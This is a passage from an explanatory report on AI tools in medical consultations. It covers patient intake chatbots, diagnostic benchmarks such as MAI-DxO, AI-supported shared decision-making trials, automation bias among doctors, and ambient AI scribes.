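In a similar example, Sorin and Klang want the tool to alert the triage clinician (who decides which patients need to be seen first) before asking more about the rash. The clinic must decide in advance which answers trigger an alert, who receives it and how. Patients must also be able to reach staff directly, without finishing the chat or approving a summary.

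Handling urgent symptoms is harder when patients chat from home. An alert sent at night is useless if nobody is on duty, so the chatbot would have to tell the patient to call the emergency number. The Boston study of AMIE could not test this because a doctor watched every chat live.

Before buying a tool, a practice can test it by having someone pose as a patient with a rash who mentions breathlessness halfway through, and timing how long staff take to find out. It should also test harmless answers, since staff who get too many false alarms may start ignoring them.

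### What people achieve with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that a capable model does not guarantee a good result. In 2024 they gave 1,298 UK adults fictional scenarios written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

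When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

Part of the loss occurred because users left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only some of the necessary information, though in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Across the whole study, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model.

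People then had trouble picking out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the users' final lists were only slightly more accurate. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

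Today's models are considerably stronger, but the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the facts, so more medical knowledge could not have closed much of that gap. Better questioning might have closed more of it. An intake tool has an advantage here because it leads the conversation and a doctor then judges its suggestions. But real patients may leave out more than the participants did, since the participants had all the facts on the page in front of them and were not ill or frightened.

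### Why high scores on written cases don't settle the matter

AI can diagnose very well when the facts are available. Microsoft's MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) uses several AI agents that work like a panel of doctors to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. Microsoft published its latest results in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

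The comparison on the hard cases somewhat favors the AI because the physicians were generalists working alone. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, points out that such cases would normally go to specialists or a team. The emergency cases are probably a fairer test of a generalist, and the gap there was still 33 percentage points. IT之家 adds that much of the system's improvement came from the underlying models, so other products built on them may also diagnose well.

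Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes similar success with real cases from a Boston emergency department. An OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in a series of experiments, including diagnosis at three points between triage and admission to hospital. But the cases were from the past, so hospital staff had already collected the facts.

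MAI-DxO had to ask for its facts, which brings its test closer to a consultation, but it did not question a patient. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduced the test, the questions go to a "Gatekeeper", a language model that has the whole case file and reveals findings on request. The Gatekeeper doesn't forget when the pain began or leave out details from embarrassment, as a patient might. The results are therefore strong evidence that MAI-DxO asks for the right information and reasons well from the answers. It has not been tested on getting that information from a worried person who describes three problems at once, or on handling an urgent answer.

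Simulated patients are a poor substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with LLMs in place of the human participants, and the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. The simulation also didn't show which scenarios real people would find difficult. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft plans a study in which patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. Microsoft has not given a start date.

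### Counting missed and misdescribed complaints

The studies of PreA and AMIE did not measure whether the intake summary captured why the patient had come. Sorin and Klang propose measuring this directly, as the proportion of patients whose summary omits or misdescribes a main symptom or concern.

To calculate it, researchers would first ask every patient the same neutral question about what they want to discuss, and withhold the answer from the AI. They would then compare that answer with the chat, the summary and the clinician's assessment. Two clinicians with triage experience would separately judge how urgent each case was, and a third would settle disagreements. The researchers would count urgent omissions separately, so that an average could not hide a missed heart symptom.

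Sorin and Klang give the example of a patient who asks for a thyroid test. A tool that records only the request misses the complaint behind it, so the chatbot asks why the patient wants the test. The patient reports being tired for several months and sleeping badly since a change of shift three weeks ago. The draft summary incorrectly dates the tiredness to the new shift. The patient corrects it, and the final version gives each problem its own start date and notes the request for a test.

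Without the correction, the doctor could easily have blamed the tiredness on the new shift, although the tiredness began months earlier. The corrected summary doesn't attribute it to the thyroid either, and leaves the cause for the doctor to investigate. Under the proposed measure, a summary containing only "requests thyroid test" would count as a missed complaint. Sorin and Klang would record wrong start dates separately, and reviewers would have to explain why each error mattered.

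The measure needs a comparison group because clinicians and patients often disagree too. In a study of 6,722 emergency patients that Sorin and Klang cite, the patient's description of the chief complaint did not match the physician's about a third of the time. The typical patient named two symptoms and the typical physician named one. Sorin and Klang suggest comparing AI intake with a nurse's questions, a brief form or the clinic's usual intake, and including patients who abandon the chat.

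So far this is only a proposal. One possible weakness is that asking patients beforehand what they want to discuss may help them organise their thoughts, so both groups might explain themselves better than patients in an ordinary clinic.

### Patients who find a chatbot difficult

There is little direct evidence about the patients most likely to struggle. Li and colleagues excluded people who had difficulty reading or writing English, Bean and colleagues required participants to speak it, and the Boston study of AMIE excluded people whose main language was not English. Good results from these studies may not apply to the people they left out.

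Even willing users can have trouble operating a chatbot. During the development of another one, P&P Care, participants found it hard to start the conversation, correct errors and control its length, according to Sorin and Klang. They recommend testing whether patients can begin describing their symptoms and fix a misunderstanding without special instruction. For people who read or type with difficulty, they suggest a tool that reads questions aloud, accepts spoken answers and reads back each corrected sentence. These ideas are sensible, but Sorin and Klang do not claim that their benefits have been demonstrated.

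Mistranslation is another risk. Sorin and Klang cite a study of children's emergency visits in which a smaller proportion of errors were potentially harmful with professional interpreters than with untrained ones. They want trained interpreters to remain available alongside AI intake. If the clinician receives a translated summary, the patient should still be able to check it in the language they used. That check won't catch translation errors, so the clinician should confirm important details through an interpreter.

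When a caregiver answers, the summary should show who said what. A daughter may have noticed a change in her father's walking that he is unaware of, but only he can say whether his chest feels tight. He may also keep quiet about some things while she is holding the phone. PreA accepted answers from relatives. In a small pilot in a children's emergency department, 31 patients or caregivers gave histories to ChatGPT-4 while they waited. The participants and the reviewing physicians rated the summaries favourably, although some details of earlier visits were missing. The treating clinicians did not use the summaries, so the pilot could not show whether the summaries improved care.

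A clinic that adopts a chatbot therefore still needs a member of staff who can take the history instead. The clinic should also check whether patients who struggle with the chatbot wait longer.

### Whether people follow advice about urgency

Some tools also advise patients on where to seek care. The app from the German company Ada Health asks about symptoms, lists likely conditions with their probabilities and recommends a level of care. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,470 adults who used Ada's tool through the app of CUF, Portugal's largest private healthcare network. The German research ministry funded the study through an EU programme. Several of the researchers worked for Ada, including the one who ran the statistical analysis, which CUF then audited.

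For 717 people, the researchers knew both what they had planned before the assessment and what they did afterwards.

| Type of care | Planned before using the app | Actually used |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 16% | 42% |
| Specialist | 50% | 30% |
| Emergency care | 13% | 21% |
| Home or pharmacist | 8% | 7% |
| Not sure | 13% | – |

The advice alone can't explain most of the shift to primary care. When the researchers asked people about their plans just after they had read the report, the share planning to see a primary care doctor had barely changed, while the share planning to see a specialist had risen slightly. The app showed which appointments they could book, including video consultations with a primary care doctor, only after that. Easy booking probably explains much of the change, though Cotte and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of the advice.

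Physicians who reviewed 382 non-emergency cases judged 64% of the visits appropriate, compared with 30% of the original plans. The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of that improvement would have happened anyway as people's illnesses developed. The participants were also a small, selected group. CUF invited 33,746 app users, but the researchers know what only 721 of them did next.

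In Cotte and colleagues' study, more people used emergency care than had planned to, although the paper describes a reduction in emergency visits. The increase isn't necessarily bad, because reviewers judged 95 of the 132 emergency visits appropriate, and 54 of those 95 were by people who had not planned to go. Some of them may have learned from the app that their symptoms were serious, while others may have got worse.

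Of the people who had planned to seek emergency care but went elsewhere, 29 had a follow-up visit that reviewers could judge, and 27 of those 29 had not needed emergency care. Of the other two, one had pneumonia and one had a suspected wrist fracture. The app had correctly told both to seek emergency care, but neither did. That is a good reason for an intake tool to alert staff as well as warn the patient.

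### Checks with the patient in the room

The clinician can catch many of these errors by asking a few questions, but how much the patient says depends on the wording. In an analysis of 302 consultations that Sorin and Klang cite, patients gave longer descriptions and mentioned more symptoms after a general opening question than when the doctor asked them to confirm a known problem. A doctor who has just read the summary will be tempted to open with a confirming question, such as "So, it's your knee?"

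1. Start with an open question, such as "What would you like to talk about today?", and compare the answer with the summary.
2. Ask whether there is "something else" the patient wants to discuss. In another study that Sorin and Klang cite, family doctors who used those words left fewer concerns unaddressed than before, and their visits did not get longer.
3. Ask what has changed since the chat. AMIE's patients chatted up to five days before their appointment, which is plenty of time for a symptom to get worse.
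4. Ask again about any fact that could make the planned treatment dangerous. For the woman with the knee, that means stomach ulcers, other medicines and allergies before prescribing anti-inflammatory tablets. If the summary says "no history of ulcers", check that the chatbot actually asked.
5. Where the summary gives a cause or an exact date, ask what the patient noticed and when.
6. If a relative answered or the chat was in another language, put the main questions to the patient directly, with a trained interpreter if necessary. Offer the patient some time without the relative.
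7. Correct the summary itself if it is wrong, because the next clinician or AI tool may copy from it.

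## Using AI when doctor and patient choose a treatment

Suppose the doctor has ruled out anti-inflammatory tablets after asking the woman with the painful knee about stomach ulcers. An X-ray shows advanced osteoarthritis, and she can carry on with exercises, try an injection or have the joint replaced. Many people improve a great deal after a knee replacement, but about 20% get no worthwhile benefit, according to *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025). A computer model can estimate her own chance of improving. Whether that chance justifies an operation and a long recovery depends on what she wants from her knee.

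### What AI can supply at each step

Shared decision-making begins when the doctor says that there is a choice. This step is easy to skip. A surgeon who says "Let's get you on the list" has already decided, perhaps without either person noticing. Software could help by flagging patients who will soon face a decision. Researchers at a German transplant centre tested this in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (2026). They randomly assigned 76 patients whose transplanted kidneys were working poorly to usual care, either alone or with an AI estimate in the health record of the risk of losing the kidney within a year. Over the next 12 months, 39% of the AI group and 40% of the control group reported a conversation about their options if the kidney failed.

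The trial could have missed a modest effect, since its protocol, *Investigating the Impact of AI on Shared Decision-Making in Post-Kidney Transplant Care*, had planned for 122 patients. But user feedback suggests a simpler explanation, that many users seldom used the estimate and found it fitted badly into their work. Clinics that want these conversations probably need to schedule time for them.

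Doctor and patient next compare the options, and AI can supply both numbers and explanations. Joint Insights, the knee program that Jayakumar and colleagues tested, uses a model that its developers trained on data from more than 700,000 knee replacement patients. The model takes the patient's age, weight, other illnesses, X-ray grade and answers to questionnaires about the knee and mental health. It then estimates the chances of a noticeable improvement after surgery and of a serious complication, such as an infected joint.

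An LLM can explain such figures or rewrite a test result in everyday language. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors describe using LLMs this way. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which GPT-4 simplified pathology reports. With the simplified reports, patients' comprehension scores rose from 5.2 to 8.0 out of 10, and the time needed to explain a report fell from 35 minutes to 10.

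Doctor and patient then have to work out what matters to the patient. In Joint Insights, she answers questions about how much lasting pain relief she wants, whether she is ready to take time off to recover, how much surgical risk she would accept and whether she feels she knows enough to decide. A chatbot could go further and ask what she would most like to be able to do again.

Some programs try to predict the patient's preferences instead of asking about them. Di Palma and colleagues cite a review of 67 studies of AI that measures or predicts what patients value. Many of the systems predicted preferences from data about the patient or about other people, and few helped patients think about their own priorities. A prediction may be useful when a patient is unconscious and nobody knows what they would have wanted. It is less needed when the patient can tell the doctor what they want.

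A program can also recommend an option. In *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), men deciding whether to have a blood test for prostate cancer saw a screen that began "Your most likely choice is:" and named one of two answers.

AI might also help doctors get better at these conversations. In research studies, trained observers score recorded consultations with checklists such as OPTION, which measure how much the doctor involved the patient in the decision. Scoring is slow, so few doctors get this feedback. An international group described on the ISDM Society's page *International Consortium for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Shared Decision Making (SDM) SIG* wants AI to do the scoring. The group has a small grant to test whether this is feasible, so clinics shouldn't expect a proven product yet.

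### An example with strokes and bleeds

In this example, a doctor offers a man with an irregular heartbeat a drug that prevents strokes but makes serious bleeding more likely. The figures are invented and cover the next few years for 100 people like him.

| | Without the drug | With the drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes | 10 | 7 | 3 fewer |
| Serious bleeds | 2 | 4 | 2 more |

The drug prevents a stroke in three of the 100 people, causes a bleed in two, and makes no difference to the rest. Whether it is worth taking depends on how bad he considers a bleed compared with a stroke, and he cannot learn that from medical data.

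If each stroke counts as 1 unit of harm and each bleed as *b* units, the total harm is 10 + 2*b* without the drug and 7 + 4*b* with it. The drug is worth taking if 7 + 4*b* is less than 10 + 2*b*, which means *b* is less than 1.5. So he should take it only if he thinks a serious bleed is less than one and a half times as bad as a stroke.

Two patients who fully understand the facts can still be right to choose differently, because they weigh the harms differently. A man who dreads being left unable to speak might count a bleed as half as bad as a stroke. The drug then lowers his total harm from 11 units to 9, so he should take it. Another man, who watched his father die of a bleed, might count it as twice as bad as a stroke. He should refuse the drug, because it raises his total harm from 14 units to 15.

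An AI program might tell him only that the drug gives him a "30% lower risk of stroke". This is true, since 3 is 30% of 10, but it leaves out the bleeding. A program could just as truthfully tell him only that the drug doubles his risk of a serious bleed, and he would probably lean against taking it. The percentage also doesn't show how many strokes the drug prevents. If his risk of a stroke were only 1 in 100, a 30% reduction would prevent 0.3 strokes per 100 people, and the drug would still cause two extra bleeds. It would then be worth taking only if he thought a bleed was less than about one-seventh as bad as a stroke.

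A recommendation alone shows the patient even less. A program that prints "Recommended: start treatment" has in effect assumed that *b* is below 1.5. Its developers may have chosen a value, or the model may have learned one from what doctors usually prescribe. Either way, the man who would count a bleed as twice as bad gets the wrong advice and can't see why.

The doctor can ask him without any algebra: "Out of 100 people like you, the drug would save three from a stroke and give two a serious bleed. How does that sound to you?" This leaves out that strokes and bleeds vary in severity and that some people hate taking tablets, but it shows him which judgement is his to make.

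### What the randomised trials found

Many papers discuss AI in shared decision-making, but few test it. *AI and shared decision-making* (2026), by Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, covers 78 publications in its results, although its abstract gives the number as 66. Thirty were conceptual papers, 20 were observational studies, mostly of attitudes, and only six were experiments. Di Palma and colleagues cite an earlier review of 39 publications that could not give an average effect because it combined trials with protocols and theoretical papers.

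*Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material* (Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial in which 129 patients took part and some used AI to help make a decision about their knees. The AI decision aid improved the quality of decisions, the level of shared decision-making, patients' satisfaction and their knee function. This trial is now mainly of historical interest because the 2025 trial tested the same aid on more patients and followed them for longer.

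The table also includes the kidney trial, the prostate trial and a small pilot from *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, which tested a chatbot that explains genetic testing for inherited cancer. Decisional conflict is how unsure, uninformed or unsupported a person feels about a choice.

| Trial | What the AI group got | What differed | What did not differ, or was not an outcome |
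|---|---|---|---|
| Knee replacement, 201 patients | Personal predictions and questions about preferences | Less decisional conflict and regret, better knee scores after 6–9 months | No significant difference in operations or satisfaction; knowledge not scored |
| Prostate cancer test, 367 men | A prediction of their own choice | Less decisional conflict, more satisfaction | Total anxiety much the same; later health not an outcome |
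| Failing kidney transplant, 76 patients | A risk estimate in the health record | Nothing significant | Conversations, shared decision-making and distress much the same |
| Genetic testing, small pilot | A chatbot that explained the test | Lower scores for decisional conflict and regret | Knowledge about the same |

The 2025 knee trial has the most encouraging results. Both groups got the same educational material. The AI group also answered the questions about preferences and got a report with their personal predictions, which they and the surgeon went over before the consultation. Patients rated how far the surgeon had offered them a choice, discussed the pros and cons and asked what they wanted. The average rating was 84 out of 100 in the AI group and 71 in the control group. Treatment matched the patient's stated preference in 91% of the AI group and 76% of the control group. Consultations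 took about the same time in both groups (24.0 and 22.5 minutes).

However, there was almost no difference between the groups on a second questionnaire about shared decision-making or in patients' satisfaction. The 2021 trial had found improvements in both. Because only the AI group answered the questions about preferences, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the predictions. Asking patients three good questions on paper, without AI, might have achieved some of it.

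The difference in knee health between the groups is so large that it is hard to believe. After six to nine months, the AI group scored 69.5 out of 100 for knee health and the control group scored 47.0. More patients in the AI group had a knee replacement (25, compared with 15 in the control group), but surgery can't explain the gap. Even if each of the ten extra operations had added 50 points to a patient's score, the AI group's average would have risen by only about 5 points.

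Jayakumar and colleagues suggest that patients who took more part in the decision also stuck to their treatment better, whether or not they had surgery. That may partly explain the result. But the patients knew which group they were in and rated their own knees, and the two treating surgeons were among the researchers. Another clinic should repeat the trial before anyone promises patients that a decision aid will improve their knees.

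### What a prediction of the patient's choice achieves

The program in the prostate trial came closest to making the decision. The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) test measures a protein in the blood. It can reveal cancer early, but it also finds cancers that would never have caused trouble, and some men then have treatment they didn't need. Reasonable men therefore disagree about whether to have the test.

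Lin and colleagues first recorded the preferences of 507 men at a Taiwanese hospital, along with their medical histories and what they cared about. They then trained a model to predict a man's preference from the other information. In the trial, all the men watched a video, talked to a staff member and rated what mattered to them. The AI group then also saw the model's prediction, which staff presented as a second opinion based on the choices of similar men.

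Men who saw the prediction felt moderately less conflict about the decision. In the AI group, 55 of 185 men (30%) accepted the test, compared with 44 of 182 (24%) in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lin and colleagues nevertheless report that the prediction strongly influenced what men chose, because 51% of those whom the program expected to accept the test did so, compared with 24% of the control group. This comparison is misleading because the program picked out men who already seemed likely to accept, many of whom would have done so without any advice. The researchers could measure the influence properly by running the model on the control group's answers and comparing men in the two groups for whom it made the same prediction.

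The predictions were not very accurate. They matched the choices of 131 of the 185 men, while simply predicting that every man would decline would have matched 130. The model had looked much more accurate in development.

Some of the men may have felt better because it helped to see their own answers reflected in a conclusion, and others because they were relieved that someone had told them what to do. Decisional conflict falls in both cases, so a low score doesn't show that a patient has understood the choice. In the genetic testing pilot, the chatbot group reported much less decisional conflict than the control group (33 against 53 out of 100), but both groups scored only about 4 out of 10 on the knowledge test afterwards. The pilot was too small to be conclusive. A buyer who sees "reduces decisional conflict" in a brochure would still need to ask whether the patients knew more.

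### Explanations that patients like

The trials above mostly tested predictions. The broadest summary of research on explanations written by LLMs is by Richter and colleagues, who found ten studies of LLMs in communication between doctors and patients. None was a randomised trial. Most compared written answers to patients' questions, often with no patient waiting for the answer.

Empathy was the only quality that could be averaged across studies with any confidence. In four studies, raters scored the AI's answers about one standard deviation higher than doctors' answers. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical AI answer seemed more empathetic than about 84% of the doctors' answers. The true difference could be anywhere from less than half a standard deviation to about one and a half, and results varied considerably between studies. Length may partly explain the difference. In one study,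 the AI's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. In another, ChatGPT matched specialists on single questions about bowel disease but seemed less empathetic than they did in back-and-forth exchanges, which are more like a consultation.

A German study in the review had a more serious finding for patients choosing a treatment. Doctors judged a few of ChatGPT's answers potentially harmful, but patients could not tell which ones and rated them highly too. The human experts in the study gave more answers that doctors judged potentially harmful than ChatGPT did. In *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?*, a commentary on the review, Mishuris, Murray and Pandita (2026) point out that the effects on trust and safety, which matter most to a health system deciding whether to use such a tool widely, are still unknown.

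The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reports that AI-assisted explanations before an operation made patients in a prostate cancer trial less anxious. The trial did not test whether an LLM helps patients decide whether to have surgery.

### Values, old data and false precision

Value judgments can enter a program before it makes a recommendation. Joint Insights counts an operation as a success if the patient's knee improves by at least a noticeable amount. The woman who wants to go hill walking may need much more improvement than that, so a 75% chance of "benefit" could mean a much smaller chance of what she wants. The program also predicts only the results of surgery. She gets a personal figure for the operation but general information about exercises, so surgery may look like the more scientific option. Jayakumar and colleagues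 hope that future versions will predict the results of other treatments too.

An LLM's instructions can change the values it applies. Di Palma and colleagues note that a system told to take an insurer's point of view may favour different outcomes from one told to take the patient's, even when the medical facts are identical. A clinic should therefore ask the supplier what the program is designed to achieve, and for whom.

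Old or unrepresentative data can do as much damage. Lin and colleagues recruited their participants at one hospital in 2017 and 2018. A clinic elsewhere that used the model today would be telling men what Taiwanese patients preferred eight or nine years ago, before any later changes in how doctors follow up a raised PSA. The knee model draws on a very large American dataset, but everyone in it had an operation, so its predictions are probably less reliable for people whom surgeons would usually turn down. Di Palma and colleagues cite a review of 26 studies in which patients often found AI decision aids understandable and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information and missing risk factors.

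A precise figure can also conceal how uncertain it is. Suppose the program says that the man with the irregular heartbeat has a 10% risk of a stroke, but his true risk could be anywhere from 6% to 14%. If the drug still prevents 30% of strokes, it prevents between 1.8 and 4.2 per 100 people. At the low end, the drug is worth taking only if he considers a bleed less than 0.9 times as bad as a stroke. At the high end, that limit rises to 2.1 times. A man who thinks the two are equally bad should therefore refuse the drug at the low end and take it at the high end, and showing him the estimate as "10.3%" would not help him choose.

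Suppliers often describe accuracy with a measure called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The knee model scored 0.77 for predicting benefit, which means that if you compare a patient who benefited with one who didn't, the model gives the higher chance to the one who benefited 77% of the time. Tossing a coin would score 0.5. The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and a model that ranks them well can still give everyone a figure that is too high. Buyers should therefore also ask about calibration, which is whether about 70 of every 100 patients who were told "70%" did improve, and whether this holds for patients like theirs.

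### When the doctor relies on the machine too much

Experiments on automation bias suggest that doctors often fail to catch these faults, even when they know about the problem.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), researchers tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on how to use and criticise LLMs. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors were given unaltered suggestions, while the other half were given suggestions into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

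Doctors who saw the unaltered suggestions scored 85% for their reasoning, and those who saw the faulty ones scored 73%. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 90% of cases in the first group and 76% in the second. These averages include three cases in which both groups got sound advice, so the gap in the other three was probably about twice as large. A real product should not be wrong half the time, and the doctors had no patient to question. But the errors still affected their answers, even though they had been warned and were free to ignore ChatGPT.

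Other experiments had similar results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of X-rays rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, those with more training were also much harder to sway, though the size of that difference is uncertain because the sample was small.

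Doctors also miss errors in the AI-written replies they send to patients. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which primary care doctors reviewed replies that contained mistakes. More than half did not find and correct every error, and between 35% and 45% sent faulty messages unedited.

Having the program give its reasons doesn't reliably keep people from trusting wrong recommendations. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) reports that explanations sometimes increase this trust, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. The second finding suggests that making answers quick to check is a more practical remedy. The screen could list the facts behind an estimate, so that a doctor sees at a glance that the program has "no previous bleeding" for a woman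 who once had a bleeding ulcer. It probably also helps if the doctor writes down a provisional view before looking at the program's recommendation.

Doctors can use AI without relying on it too much. Tao and colleagues found no sign that doctors in working clinics copied PreA's suggestions. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee GPs in Germany, most trainees said the decision remained theirs, although three admitted that an LLM had nearly swayed them too far.

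Nearly all of this research concerns diagnosis, where researchers know the right answer and can count mistakes. In a preference-sensitive decision, there may be no single right answer. If a surgeon follows a program's recommendation to operate, no later test will show that anything went wrong, and the patient may never learn that she had a real alternative. Automation bias could therefore be more or less common in treatment choices than the studies of diagnosis suggest.

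### Whether AI gives patients more choice or less

People who argue that AI widens choice start from how little choice many patients have now. The doctor has perhaps 13 minutes, remembers average results at best, and has habits of their own, as when surgeons tend to favor surgery. Paper decision aids exist, but few clinics use them routinely. A program can give the patient figures for someone of her age and health, explain them in her language and at her reading level, and answer the same question as often as she asks it. She can use it at home with her daughter before she has to decide. It can also mention an option that the doctor didn't. She can then ask why the doctor prefers one treatment, and the doctor has to give a reason. Di Palma and colleagues describe a proposal in which this is called "soft accountability", though its proponents say that it is still a hypothesis.

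However, a computer's recommendation looks like a fact about the patient, whereas she knows that a doctor's advice is one person's opinion. She can ask what the doctor would do in her place, or go to another doctor. Neither she nor the doctor can easily see how the program weighs a stroke against a bleed, and both may feel that arguing with it would be foolish. If it predicts her preference from what similar people chose, it nudges her towards the typical choice. A doctor with an unusual fear of bleeding affects a few hundred patients, but the same bias in a popular program affects everyone who uses it, and a second opinion from a doctor with the same software is not independent. The Sichuan chatbot's leaning towards tests shows that such biases can change the care patients get.

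Weir, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship*, interviewed 42 American psychiatrists and family doctors about hypothetical cases. Some expected AI to open up conversations, while others thought patients might defer to it too readily or doctors might end up in a supporting role.

The evidence so far that AI gives patients more choice is slightly stronger than the evidence that it closes down discussion, because it comes partly from a trial with real patients making a real decision. In the 2025 knee trial, more patients said that the surgeon had offered them a choice, and more got the treatment they wanted. The fear that AI will close down discussion rests mainly on simulations and reasoning. Even in the prostate trial, 33 of the 67 men who read that they would most likely accept the test turned it down.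 But the knee trial doesn't give the same support to a product that only prints a recommendation, because its program kept predictions separate from questions about preferences, and the surgeon went through the report with the patient.

Whatever the product, a doctor can help keep the discussion open by describing the options before showing the program's recommendation and by saying what the recommendation leaves out. One family doctor whom Weir and colleagues interviewed would explain to the patient what the AI recommended, then say whether they agreed and why. The patient should hear a reason in either case, because the AI's agreement with the doctor is a poor reason to choose a treatment.

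### When the patient brings a chatbot's answer

Many patients will have consulted an AI before the doctor does. Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, asked 27 patients at a Turkish cancer clinic whether they had used a chatbot since their diagnosis, and interviewed the 20 who had. These patients used chatbots to understand scan and biopsy reports, ask about side effects and prepare for appointments. One 42-year-old woman uploaded her biopsy report because she didn't understand the terms. She learned from the chatbot that she had breast cancer, and then booked her appointment with the doctor.

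The patients did not trust the chatbots blindly, and many compared the answers with what their doctors told them. The chatbots gave them temporary relief, but lasting reassurance came mainly from the doctor. Some kept quiet about using a chatbot because they feared that the doctor would judge them. An oncologist conducted the interviews, so others may have held back during them too. The findings come from one clinic and can't show how common these experiences are, but they give doctors a good reason to ask patients about chatbot use.

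The doctor should ask about chatbot use in a way that makes it easy to say yes, such as "Lots of people ask a chatbot before they come in. Did you, and what did it tell you?" If the patient has the conversation on her phone, the doctor should read what she typed as well as the reply, because the chatbot's answer is based only on what she told it and her wording can bias it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, point out that patients often suggest the diagnosis they favour or stress the symptoms that fit it, which may make the model more likely to agree with them. Dullabh and colleagues add that patients may mistake a confident tone for accuracy.

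Suppose the woman with knee osteoarthritis arrives with a chatbot's advice to take anti-inflammatory tablets for three months before considering surgery. That would be reasonable for many people with her condition. The doctor reads the question she asked the chatbot and sees that she didn't mention her ulcer. The doctor can then explain why the advice makes sense for someone who has never had an ulcer but is dangerous for her. She also learns what to include the next time she asks a chatbot.

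The rest of the patient's conversation with the chatbot may be even more useful. Perhaps she asked three times how long she would be unable to drive after a knee operation. It may turn out that she drives her husband to dialysis twice a week and didn't think the surgeon would be interested. No model trained on knee operations would have had this information, and it may well decide which treatment she chooses. The doctor can then ask whether someone else could drive him for a while and, if so, whether she would want the operation.

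Sometimes the patient will still prefer the chatbot's advice. A psychiatrist in Weir and colleagues' study imagined a patient saying "I agree with the machine and not you" and thought it would make for a good discussion. The discussion will be better if doctor and patient first find out what they disagree about. If they disagree about a fact, such as how often knee replacements fail, they can look it up in a guideline or a trial instead of asking the chatbot again. If they agree on the facts but the patient minds the risk of surgery more than the doctor would, the doctor should accept her decision and help her carry it out.

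Patients can get more from a chatbot by changing what they ask. A patient who asks "Should I have a knee replacement?" invites a recommendation that reflects somebody else's values. She would do better to list her illnesses and medicines, ask what happens to 100 people like her with each option, including doing nothing for now, and ask where the figures come from. She can then check the figures with her doctor.

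## Writing the visit note from a recording

If the woman with the painful knee decides to see a surgeon about a replacement, her doctor has to write a visit note and a referral. An ambient AI scribe can draft both from a recording of the conversation. In the best studies, scribes save doctors only a little time. They seem to do more to reduce burnout, though nobody has fully explained why.

### From conversation to signed note

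The doctor tells the patient about the scribe and starts recording, often on a phone. At Stanford, for example, doctors record through the mobile app of Epic, the hospital's EHR (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*).

Speech recognition software turns the sound into text, and the scribe works out who said what. If a patient's daughter is in the room and says "I had a bleeding ulcer", the scribe has to recognize that she is describing her own illness, not the patient's. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan and Heng (2026) studied Note Buddy, a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for its own use. They report that it identifies the speaker and the language of each word, so it can follow a conversation that switches between English and Mandarin.

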